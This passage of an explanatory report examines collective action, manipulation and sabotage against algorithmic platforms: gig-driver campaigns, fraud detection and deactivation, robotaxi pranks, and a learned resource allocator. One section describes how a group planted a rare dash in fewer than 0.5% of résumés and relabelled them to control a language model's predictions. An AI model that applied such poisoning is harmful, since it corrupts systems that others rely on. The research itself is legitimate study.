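- Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly ordinary data with the signal favour another label over the target.
- ε measures how far the classifier falls short of the best one for its data.

Suppose a freelance platform has 100,000 profiles, 500 of them belong to the group, and one in 10,000 ordinary profiles contains the mark. With Δ at its maximum and a perfect classifier, the bound is 1 − 199 × 0.0001, or about 98%. Only about 10 ordinary profiles contain the mark, so the group's 500 dominate what the classifier learns about the mark. If one in 100 ordinary profiles contained the mark, there would be almost 1,000 of them against the group's 500, and the bound would guarantee nothing. The group would then need about 9% of all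 users to guarantee a success rate of 90%.

Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelance platform, using a language model that tagged each résumé with IT skills. Group members inserted a rare dash every 20 words in their résumés and changed the résumés' labels to the target skill. Altering fewer than 125 résumés, less than 0.5% of the training data, gave them control of the model's predictions for résumés with the dash.

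Few freelancers could change the label a platform learns from, so the researchers also tried a version in which only people who already had the target skill added the dash. Getting the skill onto the model's list of predictions took about 10% of those people, or 1–5% of all résumés, depending on the skill, but this didn't reliably make it the top prediction. Training the model for longer made both methods more effective, so it isn't a defence against them.

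A dispatch model that learns from completed trips, as DiDi's does, could have a similar weakness. A rare signal is probably harder to find there, because driving in an unusual pattern takes time and fuel, whereas a freelancer can add a stray dash with no effort.

A group also has to persuade people to join. In a simple model that Hardt and colleagues give, joining costs c, each member gains S, and outsiders get a share γ of that gain without joining. Joining pays only if

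S > c ÷ (1 − γ)

If the burden of joining is 0.2 and outsiders get half the gain, everyone has a reason to join once the group's success rate exceeds 40%. If outsiders get 90% of the gain, the success rate would have to exceed 200%, which is impossible.

### Rival groups and careless members

Several groups may try to influence the same system without knowing about one another. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two groups, each using a different character to promote a different skill. In one case, groups that succeeded almost every time alone succeeded only about 25% of the time when both acted, probably because the software that prepares text for the model treated the two characters as identical, so the model was trained on contradictory examples. With another pair of characters, small groups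 helped each other.

Neither group could easily have predicted this without access to the model. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theoretical guarantee to any number of groups. One of its measures of their joint success is the result of the least successful group.

Members can also get their instructions wrong. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) simulated groups in which some members used the wrong character and a random label. When a group made up 0.5% of all users, enough of these errors cut its success rate from nearly 100% to below 60%. A group half that size did better with 10% of its members in error than the larger group did with 40%.

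The larger group lost even though more of its members followed the instructions correctly (0.3% of all users, against 0.225%). Members who made mistakes therefore harmed the group more than they would have by not taking part. An infiltrator could exploit this by spreading false instructions. Groups of this size lost much less when members got the character wrong but the label right.

### The #DeclineNow campaign

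Drivers can also act together against a fixed rule. In 2019, two drivers for the US food delivery company DoorDash, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, started a campaign called #DeclineNow. They had noticed that when a driver declined an order, the app seemed to offer it to another driver for slightly more, perhaps $0.25. They urged drivers to decline any order that paid less than $7.

*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) models the campaign. An order starts at $4, and the app offers it to a random idle driver. Each refusal adds $0.25, and the app picks again at random, possibly choosing the same driver. Campaigners accept only at $7, which takes 12 refusals, while other drivers accept any offer. A campaigner therefore gets the order only if all 13 offers go to campaigners. If they make up a share q of the idle drivers, the chance of this is q¹³.

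The table applies this to ten idle drivers.

| Campaigners among ten idle drivers | Chance the order goes to a campaigner at $7 | Each campaigner's chance of getting it | Each other driver's chance | Other drivers' average pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.002% | 20% | $4.25 |
| 9 | 25% | 3% | 75% | $5.14 |
| 10 | 100% | 10% | – | – |

If nine of ten drivers join the campaign, the tenth will probably take the first order and benefit from the others' refusals. But that driver is then busy for half an hour, so the next order can only go to a campaigner. A large campaign can therefore work as long as few other drivers are waiting.

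The campaign works best when drivers are scarce. In the model, one order arrives each minute and takes 30 minutes to deliver, which is enough work to keep 30 drivers busy. With 30 drivers or fewer, at most one is idle when an order arrives, and the app has to keep raising its offer to that driver. After $3.60 in car costs per order, a campaigner earns $6.80 an hour and a driver who accepts everything earns $0.80.

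Sigg and colleagues prove that the campaign always raises drivers' average income. When there are too many drivers, though, campaigners can earn less than drivers who accept every offer. The researchers suggest that campaigners work in shifts. If 80 of 100 drivers join and split into four shifts, only 40 drivers are on the road at a time. The drawback is that campaigners then make up half of the drivers on the road instead of four-fifths.

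The model assumes that customers never cancel, however late their order is. An order goes undelivered only if every driver is busy when it arrives. Otherwise a driver eventually accepts it, no matter how many refuse it first. Real customers would cancel some late orders, so the model probably overstates what drivers gain.

Evidence from practice is limited. In an experiment that drivers ran themselves, those who accepted every offer grossed $12.41 an hour, while those who declined low offers grossed $21.15. This suggests that drivers can earn more by being selective, but it doesn't show that the campaign raised pay generally, since the selective drivers may have left the low offers to others. In 2023, James Farrar, a gig-worker activist, wrote that Deliveroo's offer for one delivery rose from £6.04 to £9.20 over 90 minutes of refusals.

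### Bargaining or manipulation

The main argument against such campaigns is that they hurt people outside them. Someone waited at least 90 minutes for the Deliveroo order, and higher pay for drivers has to come from customers, restaurants or the platform. Other workers can also lose jobs if a hidden mark gets one freelancer a "highly qualified" label and the client passes over someone who really is highly qualified. Platforms that treat drivers as independent businesses can also argue that competitors shouldn't agree on a minimum price.

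Drivers can reply that the platform already sets one price for all of them. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers were workers, not independent contractors. Strikes also inconvenience customers, but most democracies allow them because a single employee has little power against an employer.

Drivers have even less information than most employees. Binns and colleagues report that Uber bars UK drivers from asking passengers what they paid. In the year after Uber began setting fares and pay separately, passengers paid more, while the drivers in the study spent more time waiting without pay and most earned less per hour. An Uber spokesman had earlier said that the company's share had "remained stable for many years".

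A platform could answer that hidden pay rules don't justify deceiving it, and that drivers have honest ways to seek change, such as pooling their data. *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes how platforms often dismiss drivers' stories as cherry-picked. The researchers worked with a Colorado union to build a tool that collected records of more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers and estimated the platforms' share of each fare. Organizers said the tool helped them shape and pass a state transparency law in 2024, after a similar bill failed the year before. But this took more than a year and the help of a research team, which few groups of drivers have.

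Hardt and colleagues call their approach to collective action "decidedly not adversarial" because users are legitimately pursuing their own interests. In their study of two groups, Karan and colleagues object to calling such users "attackers" because the term implies that the system is good for everyone, but they accept that people could use the same methods for worse ends.

Whether a campaign deceives anyone seems a better test than whether it is coordinated. A driver who declines a $4 order is honestly telling the app that $4 is too little. This makes #DeclineNow easier to defend than a false label on a résumé or the airport log-offs, in which drivers who were ready to work pretended to be unavailable. The test is incomplete, because an honest refusal can still leave a sick person without a ride.

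### What a flag should lead to

Platforms can warn drivers, lower their priority for trips, suspend them or close their accounts (deactivation). The right penalty depends heavily on how many of the drivers flagged by a detector are honest.

Suppose 1% of 100,000 drivers cheat, and a detector flags 95% of cheats and 2% of honest drivers. It would flag 950 cheats and 1,980 honest drivers, so about two-thirds of the people flagged would be honest, as in the earlier example with 10,000 drivers.

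| Penalty for everyone flagged | Cost to the 1,980 honest drivers | What the platform can put right |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Worry, and time spent replying | It can withdraw the warning |
| Lower priority | Fewer or worse trips | It can restore priority, but can't easily tell which trips each driver lost |
| One-week suspension | 1,980 weeks of work, or about 38 years in total | It can pay for lost earnings |
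| Deactivation | All income from the platform | It can reopen the account, but some drivers will have sold their cars |

Lower priority may be the hardest penalty to contest, even though it looks mild, because a driver can't easily tell it from a slow week. It can also punish legitimate refusals. A platform that gives lower priority to anyone who declines many trips penalizes drivers who avoid dangerous pickups along with #DeclineNow campaigners.

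A second check can make severe penalties much safer. If it is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, about 903 cheats and 40 honest drivers will fail both checks, so 96% of those who fail both are cheats. But the mistakes are unrelated only if the second check uses new evidence, such as the driver's explanation or a record from another source. Running similar software on the same data would mostly repeat the first check's errors.

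This matters more when screening is frequent. If the detector runs monthly and its errors are independent from month to month, an honest driver has a 22% chance of being falsely flagged at least once in a year.

### Deactivation and appeals

Researchers can rarely see how often platforms deactivate honest drivers. The best figures are for Chicago and come from the Economic Hardship Reporting Project's *Rideshare drivers want a fair hearing before losing their jobs* (2026). Platforms there deactivated more than 30,000 drivers between January 2019 and July 2026 and reinstated about 3.5% of them.

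If the detector in the example had flagged those drivers and appeals had corrected every mistake, about two-thirds would have returned. The figure could be low because platforms are much more careful than the example assumes, because appeals miss many mistakes, or because many drivers never appeal. The figure can't be used to tell these explanations apart, since it covers everyone deactivated for any reason.

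Gregory Hardin, who had driven for Uber for about two years, told the project that the company flagged his account after he logged in from a new iPhone, and then deactivated him. He wrote a long appeal and sent repeated emails, without success. A login from a new device is a reasonable warning sign that someone has sold or shared an account, but it can also mean that an honest driver bought a new phone. If Hardin's version is accurate, a receipt and an identity check could have settled the matter.

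Uber says people review every appeal, and Lyft says it phones or emails drivers during an investigation and lets them submit documents. Drivers say they have to make their case through an app, which is especially hard for those who speak English as a second language.

Deactivation can also deter legitimate organizing. Tia Koonse of the UCLA Labor Center warns that removing one driver may be enough to frighten others out of joining a union. Software that looks for coordinated behaviour could make this worse, since union members also log off together. In August 2026, Illinois passed a law that lets drivers unionize and could lead to a new appeals process. A driver contesting a deactivation could then have a union representative.

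### The EU Platform Work Directive

The EU has gone further than most US states. Its Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives people who work through apps several rights over automated decisions.

According to Wang and Fielbaum, Article 9 requires a platform to tell workers the main parameters of its automated decisions, how important each one is, and how workers' own behaviour affects the result. The platform doesn't have to publish formulas, so it can explain that it checks for shared accounts without giving the exact pattern that triggers a flag.

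Article 10 requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Under Article 11, the platform must give written reasons for such a decision. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

These duties need not be expensive. At half an hour each, reviewing all 2,930 flags in the example would take 1,465 hours, less than a year's work for one person. The greater danger is that reviewers will approve whatever the software recommends. A reviewer who sees only the flag cannot tell the 1,980 honest drivers from the 950 cheats, so the law will protect drivers much better if reviewers also look at fresh evidence.

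Most drivers in the EU can't yet rely on these rights. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reported the next day that all the others had missed it. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having adopted the required laws. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists with the other three. About half of the remaining countries were debating bills, and France was still drafting one.

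Germany was also far behind. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) report in *Employees without Employers* that the German upper house was still asking the government for a draft a month before the deadline. The upper house also suggested requiring food delivery platforms to employ their riders directly. Bronowicka and Kocher support this because many riders work for subcontractors, which can make it hard to know who is responsible for a decision.

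Countries that missed the deadline risk fines. In the meantime, their drivers generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform, because an EU directive binds governments and applies to companies only through national law.

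## Sabotage and obstruction by people who seek no reward

Closing an account is a harsh penalty for someone who earns a living through it, but means little to someone who wants the platform to fail. The men who sold places in the JFK taxi queue would have had no reason to continue if drivers had stopped paying. People who throw eggs at robotaxis earn nothing from it, so a better payment rule would not reduce their incentive.

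Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2008), in *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*, study a player whose only goal is to make everyone else worse off, so a fine doesn't affect that player's choices.

Most real saboteurs are probably less single-minded. Like the spiteful bidder who raises other people's prices when it is safe, they will give up only so much to cause trouble. Suppose a prankster would pay $20 for an evening of chaos. A $5 fee wouldn't deter them, but a $50 fee would. The coordinator can also limit the chaos, which reduces what the prankster would pay to cause it.

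### The price of malice

Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006), in *When Selfish Meets Evil*, introduced the price of malice to measure how much harm malicious players do among people who are merely selfish. As Babaioff and colleagues describe it, the measure is a ratio:

price of malice = price of anarchy with b malicious players ÷ price of anarchy with none

Babaioff and colleagues object that the two worst cases in this ratio may come from different networks. They compare a single network with itself, for a very small share of malicious traffic:

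price of malice = % rise in the other drivers' travel time ÷ % of traffic that turns malicious

By this second definition, the price is zero on Pigou's two roads, because selfish drivers all take the narrow road anyway and the most harm a malicious driver can do is to take it too.

The price of malice can be much higher when one car can delay many others. Suppose 1,000 cars an hour cross a town on ten parallel streets, 100 on each. Travel time is proportional to traffic, and a street with 100 cars an hour takes 10 minutes. Ten drivers then turn malicious, and each drives along all ten streets in turn, using empty side roads to get back. Every street now carries 99 honest cars and 10 malicious ones, so an honest trip takes 10.9 minutes. One percent of the drivers have added 9% to everyone else's travel time, so the price of malice is 9.

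Babaioff and colleagues prove that the "price of malice" in a network like this is d(m − 1), where m is the number of streets and d measures how steeply travel time rises with traffic. In the example, d is 1. If travel time rose with the fourth power of traffic, the same ten cars would add 41%.

Better routing of the honest cars wouldn't help, because they are already spread as evenly as possible. *The Effect of Malice on the Social Optimum in Linear Load* (2009) similarly shows that even when a coordinator routes all the honest traffic for the common good, the harm can grow in proportion to the number of parallel links.

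Limiting each car to one street would help a great deal. The ten malicious drivers could all crowd onto the same street, but honest drivers would move to the others until every street again had 100 cars.

### How malice can improve traffic

The price of malice can also be negative, which Babaioff and colleagues call the windfall of malice. In their network, commuters can cross a first bridge, take one of two middle streets, and cross a second bridge. They can also take one of two bypasses, each of which avoids the middle streets and one of the bridges. With times added for illustration, each bridge takes 30x minutes and each middle street 60x minutes, where x is the share of all drivers who use it. Each bypass always takes 60 minutes.

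Without malice, everyone takes the middle streets. Then 10% of drivers turn malicious and drive over both bridges and along both middle streets.

| Minutes | No malicious drivers | 10% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| First bridge | 30 | 29 |
| Middle street | 30 | 31 |
| Second bridge | 30 | 29 |
| Honest driver's whole trip | 90 | 89 |

The malicious drivers slow the middle streets, which pushes about 7% of all drivers onto the bypasses. Each diverted driver uses one bridge instead of two, so the bridges are emptier and everyone gains.

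This improvement is not a reason to tolerate sabotage, because a toll on the middle streets worth three minutes of a driver's time would bring the same improvement and also raise money.

Fear of malice can help too. Moscibroda and colleagues studied computer owners deciding whether to install anti-virus software. Malicious owners can leave the others better off if the others are very risk-averse, because frightened owners are more likely to protect their machines. Gairing (2008), in *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games*, found that the worst equilibrium can also improve when each player is malicious only with some probability.

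*Fear in Mediation* shows that a coordinator can get this benefit in some games just by giving people advice, but proves that advice can't improve on the best equilibrium in the road networks of Babaioff and colleagues.

### Fifty robotaxis on a dead-end street

In July 2025, 50 people went to a long dead-end street in San Francisco at dusk and each ordered a Waymo, a driverless taxi from Google's parent company, at the same time. *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025) relays the account of the organizer, software engineer Riley Walz. Nobody got into the cars, which left after about ten minutes. Waymo charged a $5 no-show fee and eventually stopped all rides within two blocks until the morning.

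Walz called it a "WAYMO DDOS", after the distributed denial-of-service attacks that flood a website with requests. It cost the group about $250 and kept the cars waiting for about eight hours in total, so Waymo collected roughly $30 per hour of waiting. That hourly figure doesn't account for the time the cars spent driving there or the rides that people nearby lost overnight.

*A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos* (Hong, 2026) reports that California requires makers of driverless cars to show that they can safely monitor and update their fleets and that they follow federal cybersecurity guidance. These rules did not prevent the prank because nobody hacked anything. The customers and bookings were real, but the customers did not intend to travel.

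*Zubers Against Zlyfts Apocalypse* (2016) used data from 75 million taxi trips to estimate what an attack using fake bookings would cost and how much damage it would do. It concluded that raising the attacker's cost above $15, presumably per booking, could protect fleets in New York.

Waymo's fee was a third of that, but tripling it might not have stopped the stunt. The estimate is based on an attacker who weighs the total bill against the damage. Here 50 people split the bill, so each would have owed only $15 for an evening that left everyone "giddy", as Walz put it. A fee that rises with each unused booking would deter one person with 50 accounts, if the company could link them, but would do little against 50 friends who each book once. A higher flat fee would also hurt honest riders who couldn't find their car.

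### Traffic cones and eggs

Two years before the booking stunt, the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel found that putting a traffic cone on a driverless car's hood would disable it. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) describes the group's "Week of Cone", which came just before a hearing on whether Waymo and Cruise could run their services around the clock. The group told people to choose empty cars.

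Safe Street Rebel argued that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, and the city's fire chief made similar complaints. Her department had logged 66 incidents since May 2022, including cars that ran over hoses or blocked fire engines. Cruise replied that the cones had little effect on its fleet and could cause congestion. The point about congestion is fair, since a disabled car can also block a bus.

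People who protest over a problem like this may stop if someone fixes it. A company can't fix it with fees, but it can keep its cars away from fires, and regulators can require it to. Politics can also give objectors much of what they want. Hong reports that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has refused to renew Waymo's licence, citing the livelihoods of taxi drivers.

The motive is much less clear in Denver, where Waymo opened its service in September 2026. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man stopping a Toyota in front of a Waymo, surrounding it with cones so that it can't leave, and throwing eggs at it. The Toyota belongs to a company that supplies cars to Lyft drivers, which suggests, but doesn't prove, a grievance about competition.

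Waymo counts at least 30 such attacks and has reported seven to the police, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). The company had to take cars out of service and spent about $2,000 on cleaning. This is a nuisance for a company whose cars drive about 4 million miles a week, but it matters more in Denver, where Waymo began with only "dozens" of cars for 60 square miles, according to The Colorado Sun (2026).

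The district attorney's office said it didn't believe a crime had occurred, "because there was no damage". It is still collecting evidence and working with the City Attorney to find another legal way to stop the man. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reported on December 3 that he still faced no charges.

### Should a driverless car always give way?

These tactics work because driverless cars stop for obstacles. In the extreme case, which engineers call the freezing robot problem, people learn that a machine always gives way and step in front of it whenever they like, so it can't move forward. People also exploit cooperative machines in laboratory games.

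*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tests a vehicle that sometimes doesn't give way. Every half second, the vehicle predicts whether it and a pedestrian are about to collide. If so, it chooses at random between full speed and half speed. The chance of slowing rises toward one half as the two get closer. Because the vehicle is never certain to slow, the pedestrian always has some reason to let it pass.

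The researchers had 27 people make 20 crossings each in front of a real vehicle. For safety, they limited the vehicle to 0.2 metres per second, made the pedestrians take small steps, and put a person on board with a stop switch. When a collision was possible, the pedestrian eventually went first 57% of the time and the vehicle 43%, so the vehicle did make progress.

The pedestrians acted as if avoiding a collision was worth only three seconds to them, whereas Soni and Fox would expect people in real traffic to value it at millions of seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that the pedestrians were also avoiding the discomfort of a near miss. The pedestrians may simply not have been afraid of such a slow vehicle. The person on board made three emergency stops, and each time the pedestrian admitted to deliberately testing the stop switch. These pedestrians said they would have been less aggressive without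 it.

A simpler, one-step version of the game shows why this approach is poorly suited to saboteurs. Let q be the chance that the vehicle won't give way. Stepping out stops being worthwhile when

q ≥ value of going first ÷ (value of going first + cost of a collision)

| Person | Value of going first | Cost of a collision | Smallest q that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in a hurry | 5 seconds | 1,000,000 seconds | 1 in 200,000 |
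| Prankster who enjoys stopping the car | 600 seconds | 1,000,000 seconds | 1 in 1,700 |
| Pedestrian who isn't afraid of the vehicle | 5 seconds | 3 seconds | 5 in 8 |

The vehicle can't tell a prankster from a pedestrian in a hurry, so to deter the prankster it would have to expose every pedestrian who steps out to about 120 times the risk that deters someone in a hurry. Even that would not stop someone from blocking the road with a parked car. Giving way is clearly the better rule for a public fleet, although a vehicle could creep forward at a harmless speed to discourage people who are merely impatient.

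Stopping isn't always safe for passengers. In August 2025, a man climbed onto a Waymo in San Francisco with a passenger inside and cracked the windshield, according to SFist's *Guy seen climbing atop Waymo and vandalizing it charged* (2025). The car needs an alternative to stopping, such as backing away slowly when the road behind is clear, with a remote operator watching. The operator costs money, but can recognize an attack that software might mistake for an ordinary obstacle.

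### Limiting what an attack can achieve

Limiting the number of cars sent to one street would have reduced the effect of the booking stunt. A limit of one car per account would not have, because each person ordered only one. Suppose the platform sends no more than ten cars to a street until some of the riders have boarded. The pranksters then tie up ten cars instead of 50. If 50 people order cars after a real concert, and cars take five minutes to arrive and load, 40 of them leave five minutes later than they would have without the limit. Pranksters could get around the limit only by taking and paying for rides.

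Waymo's local shutdown also stopped the waste, but it gave the group a bigger disruption than the bookings had caused. Everyone within two blocks lost the service for the night. Moving pickups to a corner outside the area, with exceptions for people who can't walk that far, would have required only a short walk from most riders.

A fleet can also plan its routes for the worst case. Suppose a tunnel takes 20 minutes, a surface road takes 30, and an attacker can add 40 minutes to either one by blocking it.

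| Average trip in minutes | No attack | Tunnel blocked | Surface road blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every car uses the tunnel | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Half the cars use each road | 25 | 45 | 45 |

Splitting the fleet makes ordinary trips 25% longer but saves 15 minutes when an attacker would otherwise have blocked the tunnel. It shortens the average trip only if attacks happen on more than one day in four. If attacks are rare, it is better to use the tunnel and reroute when someone blocks it.

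On real road networks, a fleet has fewer ways to avoid attackers. In *A game-theoretic analysis of DoS attacks on driverless vehicles*, Shah and Nagaraja (2019) simulated delivery fleets against attackers who disable passing vehicles by interfering with their sensors. A few attackers could disrupt a whole city's fleet. Choosing routes at random was mostly ineffective, and in some cases a defence was worse than having no defence. They conclude that most cities would need better roads to protect such fleets. That is an expensive remedy for a threat that has so far consisted mainly of pranks, protests and vandalism. The attackers would also have to stay close to the cars, where people could see them.

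Falling back on a simpler system makes sense only if it performs better than the main system does under attack. Switching off I-SIG, the traffic signal software that uses radio messages from cars, would have helped during the worst simulated attack on it. But the learned controller at the Cologne junction, even while it was under attack, still beat the fixed plan. If a small attack can trigger the fallback, saboteurs can also easily inflict all its drawbacks on everyone.

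For robotaxis, manual fallback means sending someone to move the cones and drive the car away. This can shorten each attack but doesn't prevent more of them. Denver had two or three attacks a week, which one crew could probably handle along with ordinary breakdowns.

### Attacks on electricity demand

Worst-case planning is easier to justify on a power grid, because supply and demand must match at every moment and one failure can cause others. Operators already plan for the sudden loss of a major line or plant. Suppose a city needs 180 MW, and two 100 MW lines connect it to a cheap power plant. Importing all 180 MW would be risky, since losing one line would overload the other. If the operator imports only 100 MW at $30 per megawatt-hour and buys the other 80 MW locally at $50, the city pays $7,000 an hour instead of $5,400, about 30% more, to protect against a failure that rarely happens.

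Saboteurs could also attack a power grid from the demand side, by taking control of many household appliances and switching them all at once. Security researchers have simulated such attacks. How much harm they could do is disputed, partly because grids hold reserves and can automatically disconnect some customers to keep power on for the rest.

Demand response adds to the concern because it gives one company's software control over thousands of air conditioners or car chargers. Grid operators can limit how much demand any one company may switch at once, and devices can wait a random few minutes before they respond. Both measures make the program less useful in a real emergency. If devices respond at random times over ten minutes, a planned 100 MW reduction reaches only 50 MW after five minutes.

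### What the law can do

The law can reach people who don't care about fees or closed accounts, but it works best when they break something. The man who San Francisco police believe cracked the windshield faced charges within days. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) lists three counts of vandalism with damage above $400 and one count for a smaller amount with prior convictions. In Denver, cleaning came to less than $70 per attack if the $2,000 covers all 30. Most of the harm comes from trapping the cars and taking them off the road, so a prosecutor who looks only for damage will miss it.

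Denver may not be free to fill this gap itself. A 2017 Colorado law bars cities and counties from imposing their own rules on driverless vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo set for Denver launch in 2026* (2025). The law might still allow an ordinance against deliberately trapping any vehicle, since it would not single out driverless ones, but a state law would be legally safer.

Such a law should require intent, so that it doesn't punish a driver whose car breaks down in front of a robotaxi or a pedestrian who crosses slowly. It should also treat a brief protest with an empty car more leniently than trapping someone inside. Enforcement would depend heavily on the cars' own cameras, which Safe Street Rebel was partly protesting against. Footage also may not be enough to identify someone. Police in Denver have photos and video of the man with the eggs, but as of late November they reportedly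 still didn't know who he was.

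## Experiments on how an AI allocator should treat defectors

Most people who take advantage of a shared system want to keep using it, so a coordinator has to decide how to treat them. Banning them permanently protects everyone else but is harsh on anyone the coordinator flags by mistake, while letting them carry on invites others to copy them. Researchers at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to look for a better response, then tested the result on people playing a game for money.

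### Four players and one pool

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which four people share a pool of 200 points. Each round, an allocator divides points from the pool among the players, who decide how many to keep and how many to return. Returned points grow by 40%, but the pool can never hold more than 200. The game ends if the pool runs out.

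Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) give an example round in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, the preprint of the same study. Four players get 50 points each and return 14, 0, 0 and 28. The 42 points returned grow to 58.8, so the pool shrinks by more than two-thirds in one round. To keep the pool full, the group would have to return about 71% (1/1.4) of what it receives. Each player could then keep about 14 points a round for as long as the game lasted.

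The researchers first wrote a family of fixed rules:

offer to player i = w × (pool ÷ 4) + (1 − w) × pool × (i's last return ÷ everyone's last returns)

The weight w sets how equal the offers are. After the example round, with 58.8 points in the pool, the next offers would be:

| Rule | Player who returned 14 | Each player who returned 0 | Player who returned 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (w = 1) | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
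| Mixed (w = ½) | 17.2 | 7.4 | 27.0 |
| Proportional (w = 0) | 19.6 | 0 | 39.2 |

Each point a player returns adds 1.4 points to the pool. Under the equal rule, a quarter of that (0.35 points) comes back to that player in the next round. Under the mixed rule, 0.875 comes back, which is still less than the player gave up. Under the proportional rule, all 1.4 comes back as long as the pool is below its limit, so the shared pool works like four private savings accounts.

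The proportional rule therefore gives players a good reason to return points, but anyone who returns nothing gets nothing in the next round, has nothing to return, and is out for the rest of the game. A moment's inattention could cause this, because the first time a player ran out of time, the software recorded whatever amount the slider showed.

### The learned allocator against the fixed rules

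Reinforcement learning needs far more practice games than people could play. The researchers collected 537 games from real groups, trained neural networks to imitate the players, and let the allocator practise on the imitations. Its reward was the total number of points the players kept over 40 rounds, with no term for treating people equally or punishing anyone.

Koster and colleagues then recruited 640 new participants and assigned 40 groups to each allocator. The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality in what players kept, and is 0 when everyone kept the same amount.

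| Allocator | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active | Gini coefficient | Total that players kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 | Least |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 | Low |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 | Most of the three fixed rules |
| Learned | 65% | 36% or 55% | just over 0.2 | About 150% more than proportional |

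(The paper gives 55% as a share of the learned allocator's surviving games, which would be 36% of all its games. But 55% of 26 games is not a whole number, while 55% of all 40 is exactly 22, so the figure may refer to all of them.)

Inequality was low under the equal and mixed rules because most of those groups emptied the pool and everyone ended up with little. The proportional rule sustained the pool about as often as the learned allocator did, but usually only one or two people benefited. In simulations, a player left alone with the pool also tended to return more than the pool needed, which wasted points once it was full.

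The imitation players closely predicted the results with real people. In longer simulated games, the pool lasted 271 rounds on average under the learned allocator, 105 under the proportional rule and 32 under the equal rule. Game length varied widely under the learned allocator, with a standard deviation of 251 rounds, so many of those games must have ended early.

### Short exclusions, then a generous offer

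The learned allocator punished defectors often but briefly. It typically gave them nothing for about one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. It was stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was full.

The allocator has to make the first move because an excluded player can't. Players could return only whole points, so anyone who received less than one point couldn't show that they would now cooperate. A token offer wouldn't help much either, because it would leave the player too little to contribute.

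Koster and colleagues suggest that the generous offers coax people into returning more. They found that an offer was more closely related to what the player returned in the same round than to what they had returned before. This is weak evidence of coaxing, because a player who receives a larger offer also has more to return.

The allocator sometimes excluded players who had just returned a sizeable amount, according to the preprint's supplement. A short exclusion limits the harm of such a false positive to a few rounds, which is a strong argument for forgiveness even if no defector ever reforms.

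The allocator's strictness also depended on its reading of the pool's level, which someone might falsify. Koster and colleagues fed it false readings in simulation. It behaved much like the proportional rule when the reading was a tenth of the true level, and became more generous when the reading was too high. A saboteur who could make a healthy resource look depleted could therefore get other people cut off without touching their accounts.

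### A rule that fits on one line

The researchers next tried to capture the learned policy in a rule that people could understand. They kept the formula for the fixed rules but let w depend on the size of the pool:

w = (pool ÷ 200)²²

The researchers chose an exponent of 22 because it let the imitation players keep the most points. With this exponent, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full.

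| Points in the pool | w | Offer to a player who returned nothing last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0000002 | 0 |
| 160 | 0.007 | 0.3 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 194 | 0.51 | 24.8 |
| 200 | 1 | 50 |

A player who returns nothing is shut out until the pool recovers to about 169 points, and then comes back gradually. How long the punishment lasts therefore depends on how much the other players return. In the example round, the pool fell to 58.8. If the two contributors then returned everything they received, the pool would grow to 82, 115, 161 and then 200. The two defectors would miss four rounds and then get 50 points each. The contributors would keep nothing in those four rounds, which seems unfair to them.

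Someone who understands the rule can exploit this. Suppose the pool is full, three players return the sustainable 71%, and the fourth keeps all 50 points. The pool falls to 150, and the fourth player gets nothing in the next round. If the others return about 95% of what they are offered in that round, the pool refills and the defector gets another 50. Repeating this earns the defector an average of 25 points a round, compared with 14 for cooperating.

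But if the other three go on returning 71%, the pool stays at 150, the defector stays out, and they each keep 14 points a round, as much as under full cooperation. They lose points by forgiving the defector, so a group that has learned to expect cheating may never do it.

In an experiment with 40 groups per allocator, players kept more under the simple rule and the learned allocator than under the proportional rule. The simple rule and the learned allocator did not differ significantly on this measure, but the simple rule produced the most equal outcomes. Koster and colleagues then trained a new allocator on more human games and tested it against the simple rule with 80 groups each. Players kept somewhat more under the new allocator, but the amounts were less equal.

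Players clearly preferred the simple rule. They rated it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and more of them wanted to play with it again. Some of them may have preferred it partly because it came with an explanation. The instructions described how the simple rule worked, but for the learned allocator they gave only its aim of having all players make as much money as possible. Even so, the preference is a good reason to choose the simple rule for a public system, since nobody could have explained the neural network as clearly.

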